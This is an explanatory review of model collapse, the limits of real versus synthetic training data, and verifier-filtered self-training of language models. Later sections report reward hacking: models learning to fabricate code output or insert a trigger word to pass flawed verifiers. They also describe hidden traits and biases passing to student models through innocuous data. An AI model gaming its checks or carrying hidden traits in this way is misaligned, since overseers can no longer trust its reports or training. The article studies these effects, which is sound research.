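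Shumailov and colleagues describe three sources of error that can build up over generations. Statistical error arises because every dataset is finite. Expressivity error arises when a model can't represent the data, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks. Approximation error comes from the training procedure, including the choice of what to minimise. The blurring of ACE2-ERA5's rainfall by squared-error training would be an approximation error.

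Statistical error is enough to cause collapse by itself. If an event has probability $q$ and the dataset contains $M$ examples, the chance that the event never appears is

$$(1-q)^M \approx e^{-qM}.$$

Suppose a model writes 10,000 sentences. A fact it mentions on average once in 1,000 sentences will almost certainly appear, but one it mentions on average once in 10,000 has a 37% chance of being absent. If the next model learns the frequencies exactly, it gives the absent fact a probability of zero, and no later generation can recover it.

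The frequencies of the remaining facts keep changing by chance, and facts disappear one by one until, after enough generations, only one is left. The chance that a given fact is the last one left equals its original probability. Real language models assign some probability to sentences they have never seen, so they should lose facts more slowly than this.

*How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion with a simple statistical model of language. Collapse always happens when the training data are purely synthetic. When developers mix in real data, they still have to limit the synthetic data to keep the model close to the original distribution.

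### A bell curve fitted to its own samples

The speed of the loss is easiest to calculate for a Gaussian, or bell curve. Suppose we draw $n$ samples from a Gaussian of variance $\sigma^2$ and fit a new Gaussian by maximum likelihood, choosing the mean and variance that make the samples most probable. The new mean is the average of the samples, and the new variance is their average squared distance from the new mean.

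The samples' average squared distance from the true mean is $\sigma^2$. But the fitted mean follows the samples, so it is closer to them than the true mean is. The difference is the squared error of the fitted mean, which averages $\sigma^2/n$. Each generation therefore keeps, on average, a factor $1 - 1/n$ of the variance, and after $t$ generations

$$\text{average variance} = \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^{t}\sigma^2.$$

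With $n = 100$, each generation loses 1% of the remaining variance, and about 37% is left after 100 generations. With $n = 10{,}000$, it takes 10,000 generations to fall to 37%. Sampling error therefore reduces variance slowly for anything that occurs often in a large dataset, but quickly for rare subjects, which may have few relevant examples even in a huge dataset.

The 37% is an average over many runs. In a typical run, the variance falls to about 13%, but a few runs in which it happened to grow pull up the average.

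Statisticians usually correct the variance estimate by dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$, which keeps the average variance across runs constant. But Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance in each run still shrinks to zero with probability 1. With the correction and $n = 100$, a typical run has about 36% of its original variance left after 100 generations.

### Keeping the earlier data

In these calculations, each generation trains only on the output of the previous generation. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) asked in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* what happens if developers keep all the earlier data, including the original real data, and add each model's output to it.

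They proved that in linear regression the error then stays below a fixed limit. Let $\hat w_t$ be the estimate after generation $t$. Each generation adds one equally large batch of data, and in the proof every batch uses the same inputs, so the estimate is the average of what the separate batches would give. The $t-1$ earlier batches average to $\hat w_{t-1}$. The new batch comes from the previous model, so it gives $\hat w_{t-1}$ plus new noise $u_t$. Therefore

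$$\hat w_t = \frac{(t-1)\,\hat w_{t-1} + (\hat w_{t-1} + u_t)}{t} = \hat w_{t-1} + \frac{u_t}{t}.$$

The noise from generation $t$ enters with a weight of $1/t$, so it adds $1/t^2$ to the average squared error. In units of the first generation's error, the total is

$$1 + \frac14 + \frac19 + \dots + \frac{1}{t^2} < \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.645.$$

If each batch replaces the last, the noise enters with full weight and the error after $t$ generations is $t$. In a third case, developers discard the old data but generate a synthetic dataset as large as the accumulated one would have been, which separates the effect of keeping old data from the effect of having more data. The error still grows without limit, but only logarithmically.

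| Error relative to the first generation | After 10 generations | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the data each time | 10 | 100 |
| Replace them with a growing synthetic dataset | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Keep everything | 1.55 | 1.63 |

Gerstgrasser and colleagues then trained language models from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories with 470 million tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote these stories, so even the "real" data in this experiment are synthetic. Each model generated a new set of stories as large as the original set. The scores below are losses on the original kind of story. Loss is the natural logarithm of perplexity, and lower is better.

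| Model | Generation 1 | Generation 4, everything kept | Generation 4, data replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 |
| Same, sampled at temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 |
| Llama 2, 12 million | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 |
| Llama 2, 42 million | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 |
| Llama 2, 126 million | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 |

Replacing the data with a larger synthetic dataset gave the GPT-2 model a loss of 2.18 in the fourth generation, between the other two cases, as the theory predicts. By the tenth generation of ordinary replacement, its loss was 2.91 at temperature 1 (a perplexity of about 18) and 9.85 at temperature 0.3 (about 19,000). The lower temperature, which favours likely text, made the decline far worse, but only when the developers discarded the old data.

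When all the earlier data was kept, the loss fell slightly, although the theory predicts a small rise. Later models trained for more steps because the dataset had grown, which may explain the difference.

Results for images were less favourable. The researchers trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, on photographs of faces. When they kept all the data, its error still rose, though much more slowly than when they replaced the data. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories seemed to disappear, so a model can lose rare features even without a runaway error.

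A limit on the error also doesn't mean that the synthetic data helped. Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data*, obtain the same constant of $\pi^2/6$ (about 1.64) for estimating an average, and point out that using only the first, real batch would give an error of 1. After 100 generations, the accumulated dataset is 100 times as large as that batch but gives a worse estimate. With the same amount of real data, the error would be 0.01.

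### How much real data is enough

Developers can also add new real data in every generation. Suppose each generation estimates an average from $n$ examples and then discards them. A share $\alpha$ of the examples is fresh real data, and the previous model generated the rest. Let $e_t$ be the error of the estimate and $u_t$ the noise from drawing a finite sample, with variance $s$. The real examples centre on the truth and the synthetic ones on the previous estimate, so

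$$e_t = (1-\alpha)\,e_{t-1} + u_t.$$

In the long run, the error variance $V$ no longer changes from one generation to the next. It must satisfy $V = (1-\alpha)^2 V + s$, which gives

$$V = \frac{s}{1-(1-\alpha)^2}.$$

The recursion has the same form as for weather models corrected by observations, except that retraining in this example doesn't amplify the old error, so any positive share of fresh real data keeps the error bounded. But a small share still leaves a large error. $V$ is about 1.3 times $s$ if 50% of the data are real, 5.3 times if 10% are, and 50 times if 1% are.

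This formula holds only if the real data are fresh in each generation. If developers reuse the same real examples in every generation, the noise in those examples never averages out. The table compares the two cases with a model that trains only on the real part of a single generation's data. All values are multiples of $s$.

| Real share | Fresh real data plus synthetic | Same real data reused, plus synthetic | Real part only |
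|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 14.7 | 10 |
| 1% | 50 | 150 | 100 |

Synthetic examples are useful when each generation trains on fresh real data, because they carry information from discarded real data used to train earlier generations. If the generations reuse the same real data, the synthetic examples add noise but no new information.

The formula also shows that damage need not be permanent. An inherited error is multiplied by $1-\alpha$ in each generation, so if half the data are real, only about 3% of the error remains after five generations. But Xie and Hu (2026) write in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* that researchers generally consider collapse irreversible and that a collapsed model can hardly recover. In this example, that is true only if no more real data are added.

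Developers do better if they both keep the old data and add real data. Amin and colleagues worked out the exact error for this case. If real examples make up more than half of each new batch, the error variance after $t$ generations falls in proportion to $1/t$, as it would with purely real data, though it is larger by a constant factor. If the real share $\alpha$ is less than half, the variance falls in proportion to $t^{-2\alpha}$. At a real share of 10%, the number of generations must grow 32-fold to halve the error variance.

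They also found a problem in which keeping all the data isn't enough. The task is to find the point on a line that separates two classes, and each new model is the one that makes the fewest mistakes on all the data so far. If more than half of the new labels come from the previous model, the error can stop falling. Intuitively, wherever the previous model is wrong, most new labels repeat its mistake, so the next model fits the data best by repeating it too. The researchers constructed other learning methods that reach the right answer with any share of synthetic labels, but they didn't consider how much computing the methods would need.

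### When one percent of synthetic data is too much

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reach a conclusion that seems to contradict these results. They prove that even 1% of synthetic data can cause collapse. Their main result concerns linear regression on a mixture of real data and data from a source with a fixed error. For large datasets, the test error is approximately

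$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{n} + p^2c^2,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the labels, $d$ the number of input variables, $n$ the number of examples, $p$ the synthetic share, and $c^2$ the squared error of the synthetic source. The first term shrinks as the dataset grows. The second doesn't, because the fitted model ends up a fraction $p$ of the way from the truth to the synthetic source.

If $\sigma^2 = 1$, $d = 100$, $c^2 = 1$ and 1% of the data are synthetic, the second term is 0.0001. With 10,000 examples the first term is 0.01, so the synthetic data hardly matter. The two terms are equal at a million examples, and beyond that, more data of the same mixture helps little. "Collapse" here means that more data stops helping, though the model may still be very accurate.

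The error in this result persists because the synthetic data come from a fixed, flawed teacher model. Using the same mathematics, Dohmatob and colleagues also let each new model generate the next round's synthetic data, and add real data every round. They then get the formula from the previous section, $1/(1-p^2)$ with $p = 1-\alpha$, and the error again falls as the dataset grows, because the real data keep correcting the teacher.

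They do not recommend the second method because it needs a lot of real data and a way to tell that data from synthetic data. In their experiments with half the data real, five rounds of this method did worse than training on the real half alone. This may be because the real examples were the same every time, a condition under which a mixture does worse than its real part alone, as the table above shows.

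The researchers also trained GPT-2 models on children's stories mixed with a model's imitations of them. More synthetic data made the loss fall more slowly as the training set grew. Extrapolating from the theory, they expect the loss to level off eventually. When they trained on synthetic stories alone, deeper models did better than shallower ones with fewer than about 10 billion tokens and worse with more than about 30 billion.

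### Bounds for many possible outcomes

A language model has to learn the probabilities of a huge number of possible outputs, rather than a single number such as an average. In *Preventing Model Collapse*, Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026) derive a ratio of human to synthetic data that guarantees stability when a model learns such probabilities. They assume that human and synthetic examples are added to the dataset in a fixed ratio, and they allow for sampling at different temperatures.

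An earlier bound by two of the same researchers used the straight-line distance between probability distributions, which is misleading when there are many outcomes. For example, if one distribution spreads its probability evenly over the first half of 10,000 outcomes and another over the second half, the straight-line distance between them is only 0.02, even though they don't overlap at all. Marchi and colleagues instead use the Fisher-Rao distance, which is $\pi/2$ for any two distributions that don't overlap, however many outcomes there are.

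The new bound is much stricter. It depends on $\delta$, the probability of the rarest outcome in the human data. At temperature 1 and with perfect training, it simplifies to

$$\frac{\text{human examples}}{\text{synthetic examples}} > \frac{2}{\delta^2}.$$

A fair coin has $\delta = 0.5$, so the guarantee requires more than eight human examples for every synthetic one. If the rarest outcome has a probability of one in a thousand, the guarantee requires more than two million.

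These numbers don't show that a model with less human data will collapse. In the paper's equations, synthetic data at temperature 1 don't bias the model in any particular direction, so any positive amount of human data eventually brings it back to the human distribution. The bound is sufficient for stability but far from necessary at that temperature. At low temperatures, each synthetic batch exaggerates the common outcomes, so human data have more to counteract. The minimum amount needed at those temperatures is still an open question.

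### Models that learn from one another

Text on the web comes from many different models. In *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, Wu, Zhou and Su (2026) study what happens when these models train on one another's output. They draw the models as a network, with an arrow from each model to every model that learns from it. A stable source is either natural data or a model that has stopped training.

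They prove, for linear regression and a broad class of other statistical models, that the arrows determine which models collapse. A group of models that learn only from one another, with no path from a stable source, will collapse. So will every model that receives data from such a group, directly or through other models. All other models avoid collapse. The proof assumes that each source supplies at least a fixed share of the data.

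In one example, three models train only on each other's output, and a fourth trains on natural data plus the output of one of the three. The fourth model collapses even if most of its data are natural, because its synthetic data come from a source that keeps getting worse. In the average-estimating example, by contrast, a 90% share of real data would have made a model very stable, because the synthetic data came from the model itself and improved along with it.

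A model trained entirely on synthetic data doesn't collapse if those data trace back only to stable sources. In one example, a teacher that has stopped training supplies data to four other models, and all of them are stable. But if the teacher starts training on the output of just one of these students, all five models collapse, even though one student also receives natural data.

### Eight definitions of collapse

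Much of the disagreement comes from how people define "model collapse". *Position* examined 28 papers and found eight definitions. Under three of them, a model collapses when its error on real data rises drastically, rises at all, or grows without limit over the generations. Four concern changes in the shape of the distribution, in which variety vanishes, rare events disappear, distinct groups blur together, or things appear that the real data never contained. The last is a change in how much a model gains from more data.

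The Gaussian example shows that variety can disappear whether or not the error stays bounded. With the $n-1$ correction, the average squared distance between the fitted Gaussian and the original grows without limit. According to *Position*, this happens because the fitted mean wanders further and further from the true one, though readers could easily blame the shrinking variance. With maximum likelihood, the mean's steps shrink along with the variance, and the average squared distance levels off at $2\sigma^2$.

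Conclusions about the ways of using data described above also depend on the definition used. The table shows them under three of the definitions for the estimate of an average.

| Question | Replace the data | Keep everything, add only synthetic data | 10% fresh real data, old data discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the error higher than in the first generation? | Yes | Yes, up to 1.6 times | Yes, up to 5.3 times |
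| Does the error grow without limit? | Yes | No | No |
| Does it fall ever further behind the same amount of real data? | Yes | Yes | No |

Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the second definition, which is why they conclude that keeping the data avoids collapse. Wu and colleagues use the third. Dohmatob and colleagues focus mainly on the benefit of more data.

*Position* describes how two research teams interpreted the same graph differently. The error of an image generator trained on a mixture of real and synthetic faces doubled by the fifth generation, then stopped rising. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser's team said the model had avoided collapse because the error had levelled off.

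By some definitions, even the OPT-125m experiment showed no collapse. In the 2023 version of that paper, perplexity rose, then fell and settled 12.5 to 50% above its starting level. *Position* argues that the result counts as collapse mainly because later generations of the model wrote text that the first would never have produced. It questions the more catastrophic predictions but treats the loss of rare events as a real threat.

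### Synthetic text in pretraining

Developers usually add synthetic text to pretraining to improve a model, and the largest controlled study of the practice found that it can help a great deal. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. The natural text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and was not filtered for quality. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model produced three kinds of synthetic text: web pages rewritten in a clear, encyclopedic style, web pages rewritten as questions and answers, and textbook chapters written from outlines based on the web text.

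| Training data | Result, compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
| Rewritten pages only | No better |
| One third rewritten pages, two thirds web text | Same loss with 5 to 10 times less training at larger data budgets |
| Textbooks only | Clearly worse |
| One third textbooks, two thirds web text | Better after about 20 billion tokens |
| Two thirds textbooks, one third web text | Worse |

In a finer search, the best share of encyclopedic rewriting was about 30% at every scale tested. The best share of questions and answers fell from about 50% in the smallest experiments towards 30% in larger ones. The best share of textbooks was often below 5% in small experiments and rose with scale. "Best" here means the lowest loss on a varied set of real English texts. Kang and colleagues did not test whether the same mixtures are best for reasoning or factual accuracy.

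A likely reason for the difference between rewriting and textbooks is that a rewritten page still contains what a person wrote, while most of a textbook chapter has to come from the generating model's own knowledge. Style may also play a part. By inference, rewritten pages are more like ERA5, where observations correct the simulator throughout, and textbooks are more like a free-running simulation from SHiELD.

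Rewriting may also help by cleaning up bad writing. The study used unfiltered web text, so the gain might be smaller for developers who already filter their data well.

In a smaller test with Meta's Llama 3 models, larger models didn't always generate better training data. Text from the 8-billion-parameter version was more useful than text from the 3-billion one, but text from the 70-billion version was no better for questions and answers and worse for encyclopedic rewriting. Adding synthetic text to plain web text lowered the loss, even though web text alone had the widest vocabulary and the single-token frequencies closest to those of the test texts.

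Kang and colleagues see mixed evidence on collapse. Training on rewritten text caused no decline at any scale they studied, which contradicts the claim that any synthetic data must do harm. The results for textbook-style synthetic text were closer to what theories of collapse predict. But the study covers only one generation, because they did not train a new generator on the resulting models' output. Their generator was also larger than any of the models trained on its text, so the gains resemble distillation more than self-training.

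### How an emulator trained once differs

An emulator such as ACE2-SHiELD is also only one generation removed from its teacher, so errors that build up over many generations cannot affect it. The teacher, SHiELD, is fixed and is not updated using the emulator's output, which makes it a stable source in the sense of Wu and colleagues.

Sampling error is also less of a problem, since researchers can run a simulator for longer if they need more examples of rare weather. The simulator's systematic error remains, and it is the $c^2$ in the formula for strong collapse. With purely simulated data, $p = 1$ and the student inherits all of that error, which is close to what happened to ACE2-SHiELD. The formula applies only to a student that can represent its teacher exactly, so it does not cover emulators like some of Koehler and Thuerey's, which could not easily represent their solver's errors.

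Real and synthetic data are also easier to keep apart in weather forecasting, where new measurements arrive every day and nobody confuses them with forecasts. Language model developers can't separate the two as easily, because web text isn't labelled as human or synthetic. Shumailov and colleagues therefore expect companies that collected their text before language models were widely used to have an advantage.

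Weather models could also collapse if researchers retrained them in the same way. ACE2-ERA5's rainfall kept only 36% of ERA5's fine-scale variation. If a successor trained only on that rainfall and lost the same proportion, about 13% would be left. The Gaussian with 100 samples loses only 1% per generation, so it would take about 200 generations on average to lose as much.

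## Language models trained on AI answers that have been checked

If developers retrain a model on all its answers, they also train it on its mistakes. They can remove many of these mistakes by checking the answers first. A model generates several answers to each question, a verifier tests them, and the model or a student model trains on those that pass. The improved model then generates the next batch. The verifier may compare a final answer with a stored correct answer, run a program against unit tests, or check a formal proof.

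### From STaR to current recipes

In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) started with GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters, and a set of questions that had correct answers but no reasoning. They put a few worked examples in the prompt and had the model write out its reasoning and an answer for each question. They kept the reasoning only if the answer was right, fine-tuned the original GPT-J on what remained, and used the tuned model to generate the next batch of reasoning and answers.

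This loop stalls because the model learns nothing from questions it never gets right. For those questions, Zelikman and colleagues gave the model the correct answer as a hint, asked for reasoning that led to it, and removed the hint before training. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the final model scored 72.5%. A fine-tuned model 30 times as large scored 73.0%, and GPT-J fine-tuned on the answers alone scored 60.0%.

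The Chinese company DeepSeek used reinforcement learning instead, which adjusts the model after each batch to make rewarded answers more likely. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model generated 16 answers to each question, and simple rules rewarded correct answers and the required format. The method then compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rewards of the other answers to the same question:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

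Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, with a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. Each right answer gets $A = 1.73$ and each wrong one $-0.58$, so training makes the right ones more likely and the wrong ones less likely. STaR only discarded wrong answers. If all 16 are wrong, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that question, as happened with STaR.

The model's average score on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek didn't use neural networks to judge answers to the reasoning tasks, because it had found that models learn to exploit such judges during long training. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that, to make the final DeepSeek-R1 model, the company also had an intermediate version generate candidate answers, selected the best, and combined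 them with other material to make about 800,000 fine-tuning examples.

Some recent training recipes combine reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation, in which the student model generates an answer and the teacher model's probabilities show which tokens the teacher would have been more likely to produce at each step. This gives the student feedback on every token, whereas a verifier gives one score for the whole answer.

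### What a verdict adds

Suppose a share $r$ of a model's answers is right, and the verifier accepts a share $t$ of the right answers and a share $f$ of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is

$$\frac{rt}{rt + (1-r)f}.$$

If a model gets 30% of answers right and the verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, the verifier keeps 27 right and 7 wrong answers out of every 100. About 79% of the training data is then right, although the same model wrote all of it. The table shows results for different shares of wrong answers accepted, both for this model and for one that is right only 1% of the time.

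| Wrong answers accepted | Right after filtering, from 30% | Right after filtering, from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 79% | 8.3% |
| 30% | 56% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 44% | 1.8% |
| 90% | 30% | 1.0% |
| 100% | 28% | 0.9% |

Checking answers stops helping when the verifier is as likely to accept a wrong answer as a right one. On hard questions, even a fairly good verifier accepts more wrong answers than right ones, because so many of the answers are wrong.

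The result of the next round depends on the kind of mistakes the verifier makes. Suppose 79% of the student's answers are correct, the same as in its training data. If the verifier's mistakes are random, filtering raises the share of correct answers to 97%. But if the verifier always accepts one kind of wrong answer and always rejects one kind of right answer, the only wrong answers left are the kind it accepts. The verifier then passes everything the student writes, and the share stays at 79%. Random and systematic errors in a simulator differ in the same way.

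A weather observation grounds a model differently from a verifier. In the earlier example of the town, the thermometer showed that the forecast was 3 degrees too low, whereas a verifier would only have rejected the forecast. A verifier can't help if the model never proposes a right answer, and its verdicts carry less information when right answers are rare. When 30% of answers are right, a perfect verifier's verdict carries 0.88 bits on average, compared with 0.08 bits when 1% are right.

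STaR's hints are closer to a weather observation than a verdict is, because they supply the right answer. The advantage of a verdict is that nobody needs to know the answer beforehand. A proof checker can approve a proof that no person has found, whereas a thermometer can only measure the temperature where it is placed.

### How good the verifier has to be

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out a condition for questions with two possible answers. Let $p$ be the share of wrong answers from the generating model, $\phi$ the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and $\psi$ the share of wrong ones it accepts. With unlimited data, the student reaches the best possible accuracy if

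$$p < \frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}.$$

The student learns the truth if more than half of the accepted answers are right, and the opposite if more than half are wrong. Without a verifier, this means that fewer than 50% of the generated answers can be wrong. With a verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, the limit rises to 90%. The result is idealised, partly because it assumes that the verifier judges each answer independently.

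Feng and colleagues then trained a transformer to compute the eigenvalues of small matrices, which are numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space. They counted an answer as right if it was within 1% of the true values. The model's usual answer was right 20.2% of the time. At least one of its 50 most likely answers was right for 60.4% of the matrices. But the answer to which the model gave the highest probability was right only 19.2% of the time, so the model often produced a right answer but gave a wrong one a higher probability.

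New models trained on 10 million unchecked answers, 50 times the size of the original training set, did worse than the model that generated the answers. With a perfect verifier, accuracy nearly doubled. New models still beat the original when the verifier accepted every right answer and roughly half of the wrong ones. The two-answer formula puts the limit at about 25% of wrong answers, so it is only a rough guide for this task.

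The second task was to summarise news articles. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on an eighth of a dataset of articles with professionally written summaries, then had it summarise all the articles. They scored each generated summary by how many of its words also appeared in the professional summary of the same article. Training on the best-scoring eighth of the generated summaries gave better results than training on all the professional ones. Because the scores depended on the professional summaries, the selection added human knowledge to the training data.

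Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2 but was hardly better than chance at selecting useful ones. Llama-2 did better by selecting the summaries it had given the highest probability. Feng and colleagues suggest that this favoured examples that were easy to learn, and they point out that the new articles also added information.

### Mistakes that a model learns to exploit

Reinforcement learning has the same break-even point as filtering. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe a verifier by

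$$J = \text{share of right answers accepted} - \text{share of wrong answers accepted}.$$

In their theory, wrong answers die out, however slowly, if $J$ is positive and take over if it is negative. If $J$ is zero, the model learns nothing. Their experiments with a small model on programming tasks showed the same boundary. But the theory assumes that the verifier's mistakes are random, and a model can learn to produce the wrong answers that a verifier accepts.

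Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested how a verifier's mistakes affect training, using sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Random mistakes mostly slowed learning. The researchers then made the verifier accept any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to begin its answers with it and still did mostly correct arithmetic. When the word was "python", the model began writing code that it couldn't run and made up the output.

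The survey Gupta and Joshi (2026) reports that in *Checking the Checkers*, final accuracy was 85.6% with a correct verifier, 64.3% with one that accepted answers containing "Certainly", and 0.6% with one that accepted answers containing "python". The verifier's initial error rate didn't predict these results, because a rule that accepts answers containing a rare word makes few mistakes at first but many once the model has learned to use the word.

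Real verifiers sometimes reject right answers and sometimes accept wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi report that, on a standard set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model used as a verifier rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. If 30% of the answers were right, all the answers accepted by the rule-based checker would be right, compared with about 52% of those accepted by the language model. Some language-model judges also accept an answer that consists only of a colon.

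Weak unit tests may be less dangerous. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied test suites that actually let some faulty programs through. Training didn't increase the share of such programs in any of the three model families. But close to half of the reward that stricter tests would have withheld went to programs with real bugs, and this didn't show up in the average scores.

A model's agreement with itself is a poor substitute for an outside check. One common method treats the model's most frequent answer as correct. Gupta and Joshi report that this can help on small sets of questions, but that large training runs with self-generated rewards eventually collapsed. In one run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the reward itself kept rising. A little outside checking helps a lot. When researchers required a formal proof of the most common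 answer, the average score was 35.40, almost the same as the 35.56 from using the correct answers.

### The strongest solver produced the weakest students

Even a perfect verifier doesn't ensure that a student model can learn from the answers that pass. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, compared four models as teachers for computer tasks. The teachers typed commands and read the output until they finished, and the record of each attempt is called a trajectory. The researchers trained two sizes of the Qwen3 model on 8,100 successful trajectories from each teacher, covering the same tasks. They tested teachers and students on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a separate set of tasks.

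| Teacher | Teacher's score | Steps per trajectory | Actions after a relevant inspection | 8-billion student | 32-billion student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 3.8 | 2.5% | 5.6% | 15.5% |
| GLM-5 | 56.2% | 5.4 | 7.3% | 8.6% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5% | 6.7 | 6.5% | 8.6% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3% | 7.3 | 13.4% | 10.5% | 20.6% |

DeepSeek-V3.2 was the worst solver among the teachers but produced the strongest students, while Claude Opus 4.6, the best solver, produced the weakest. All the students still scored far below their teachers after training, but they had started at only 2.5% and 3.4%.

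Yang and colleagues think the difference lies in how much of each model's work is visible. DeepSeek-V3.2 often looked at a file before changing it and checked the result afterwards, while Claude usually went straight to the right commands. A student model that copies Claude's commands doesn't learn how to find out which commands a new task needs.

Several tests support this explanation. When the researchers told Claude to inspect files before changing them, the larger student trained on the new trajectories scored 19.5%, about four points more. In another test, they kept DeepSeek's inspections in the record but didn't train the student to produce some of them. Skipping half of the relevant inspections in this way lowered the larger student's score to 17.2%, compared with 19.1% when they skipped the same number at random. Length alone didn't explain the result, since students trained on the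 longest successful DeepSeek trajectories did worse than those trained on the shortest.

The larger student reached 16.1% after training on 2,500 of DeepSeek's failed trajectories, slightly more than it reached with Claude's 8,100 successful ones. A pass-or-fail filter would have discarded all the failed trajectories. The smaller student gained little from them, so learning from failures may require a more capable student.

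The study used only two students, both from one model family. Claude also wrote the training tasks, so it may have had less need for inspection than the other teachers did. The result still shows that a verifier can confirm that a task ended correctly without measuring how useful the record is to a student.

### Traits that pass the check

A student can also learn things that neither the developers nor the verifier was looking for. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025), who named the effect subliminal learning. A teacher model receives an instruction such as "You love cats" and then continues lists of three-digit numbers. The researchers discard any output that contains anything else, then fine-tune a student on the remaining numbers without the instruction. The student then often names cats as its favourite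 animal.

ACE2-SHiELD also inherited faults from SHiELD, but those faults were visible in SHiELD's output. The lists of numbers, however, contain no mention of cats, and a verifier that checked only whether they were valid lists would pass them all.

In the original form of the experiment, teacher and student start from the same base model, and *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) notes that this requirement rules out transfer between different models. A simple calculation suggests why the starting point matters. Treat the teacher's trait as a small change $\delta$ in the weights that both models started with, and let the matrix $G$ describe how the number outputs respond to small changes in weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by $G\delta$. A training step that reduces this difference moves the student's weights in the direction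 $G^{T}G\delta$. The part of that movement that points along $\delta$ is proportional to

$$\delta^{T}G^{T}G\delta = \lVert G\delta\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

Learning the numbers therefore pulls the student's weights towards the teacher's, and those weights also affect what the student writes about animals. If the student had started from unrelated weights, $\delta$ would have no particular meaning for them. The calculation doesn't guarantee that any given trait will transfer, because the pull may be weak or may mostly affect other behaviour.

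Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. It appeared in some open models when they used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less computation because it trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. The effect was strongest at intermediate matrix sizes and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the wording around the question. A Qwen model normally mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when the test used the same opening instruction as training, but in only 12.9% when the test had no opening instruction.

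Other work suggests the problem is wider than this experiment. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that preferences for animals and faces can pass through numbers to models that also process images, though the strength varied between models and preferences. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* describes a related attack by Draganov and colleagues, in which a dataset of concise answers carried biases between model families. None of the defences they tried reliably detected the biases. The fragility that Nief and colleagues found therefore doesn't apply to every form of hidden transfer.

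Filtering can also introduce bias. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) lists a method called logit-linear selection, which transfers a bias solely by selecting examples from existing data. The method starts with ordinary pairs of better and worse answers and keeps those in which a biased model favours the better answer more strongly than an unbiased model does. This suggests that a language model acting as a verifier could pass on its preferences in the same way, even if every answer it accepts is correct.

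### Students that surpassed teachers built from themselves

A developer may have no stronger model to use as a teacher. In *A Stronger Teacher Within*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) made one from the student model itself. They used mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small networks called experts but use only a few for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, uses 8 of the 128 experts in each layer.

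The researchers made a copy of each model that used many more experts at once. This copy did worse at first because the extra experts had never been used together, so the researchers trained it to match the original. They then improved it with reinforcement learning, using a verifier that checked final answers and ran unit tests. Finally, they used the improved copy as a teacher for the original model, which kept its usual number of experts. The table gives average scores on mathematics problems.

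| Model | Original | Teacher | Student, plain imitation | Student, amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 13.6 | 17.3 | 16.1 | 17.7 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 32.5 | 35.3 | 34.5 | 36.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.1 | 57.2 | 56.7 | 59.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.6 | 59.7 | 57.5 | 59.8 |

The final students did slightly better than their teachers. With DeepSeek-V2-Lite, for example, the student scored 36.2 and the teacher 35.3. For Qwen3, however, the difference in mathematics was negligible, and the teacher did better in programming. Students that only imitated the teacher scored below it in mathematics.

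The successful method amplifies the difference between the teacher and the original model. If these give an answer the probabilities $\pi_T$ and $\pi_0$, the student's target is proportional to

$$\pi_T^{\lambda}\,\pi_0^{\,1-\lambda}, \qquad \lambda = 1.25.$$

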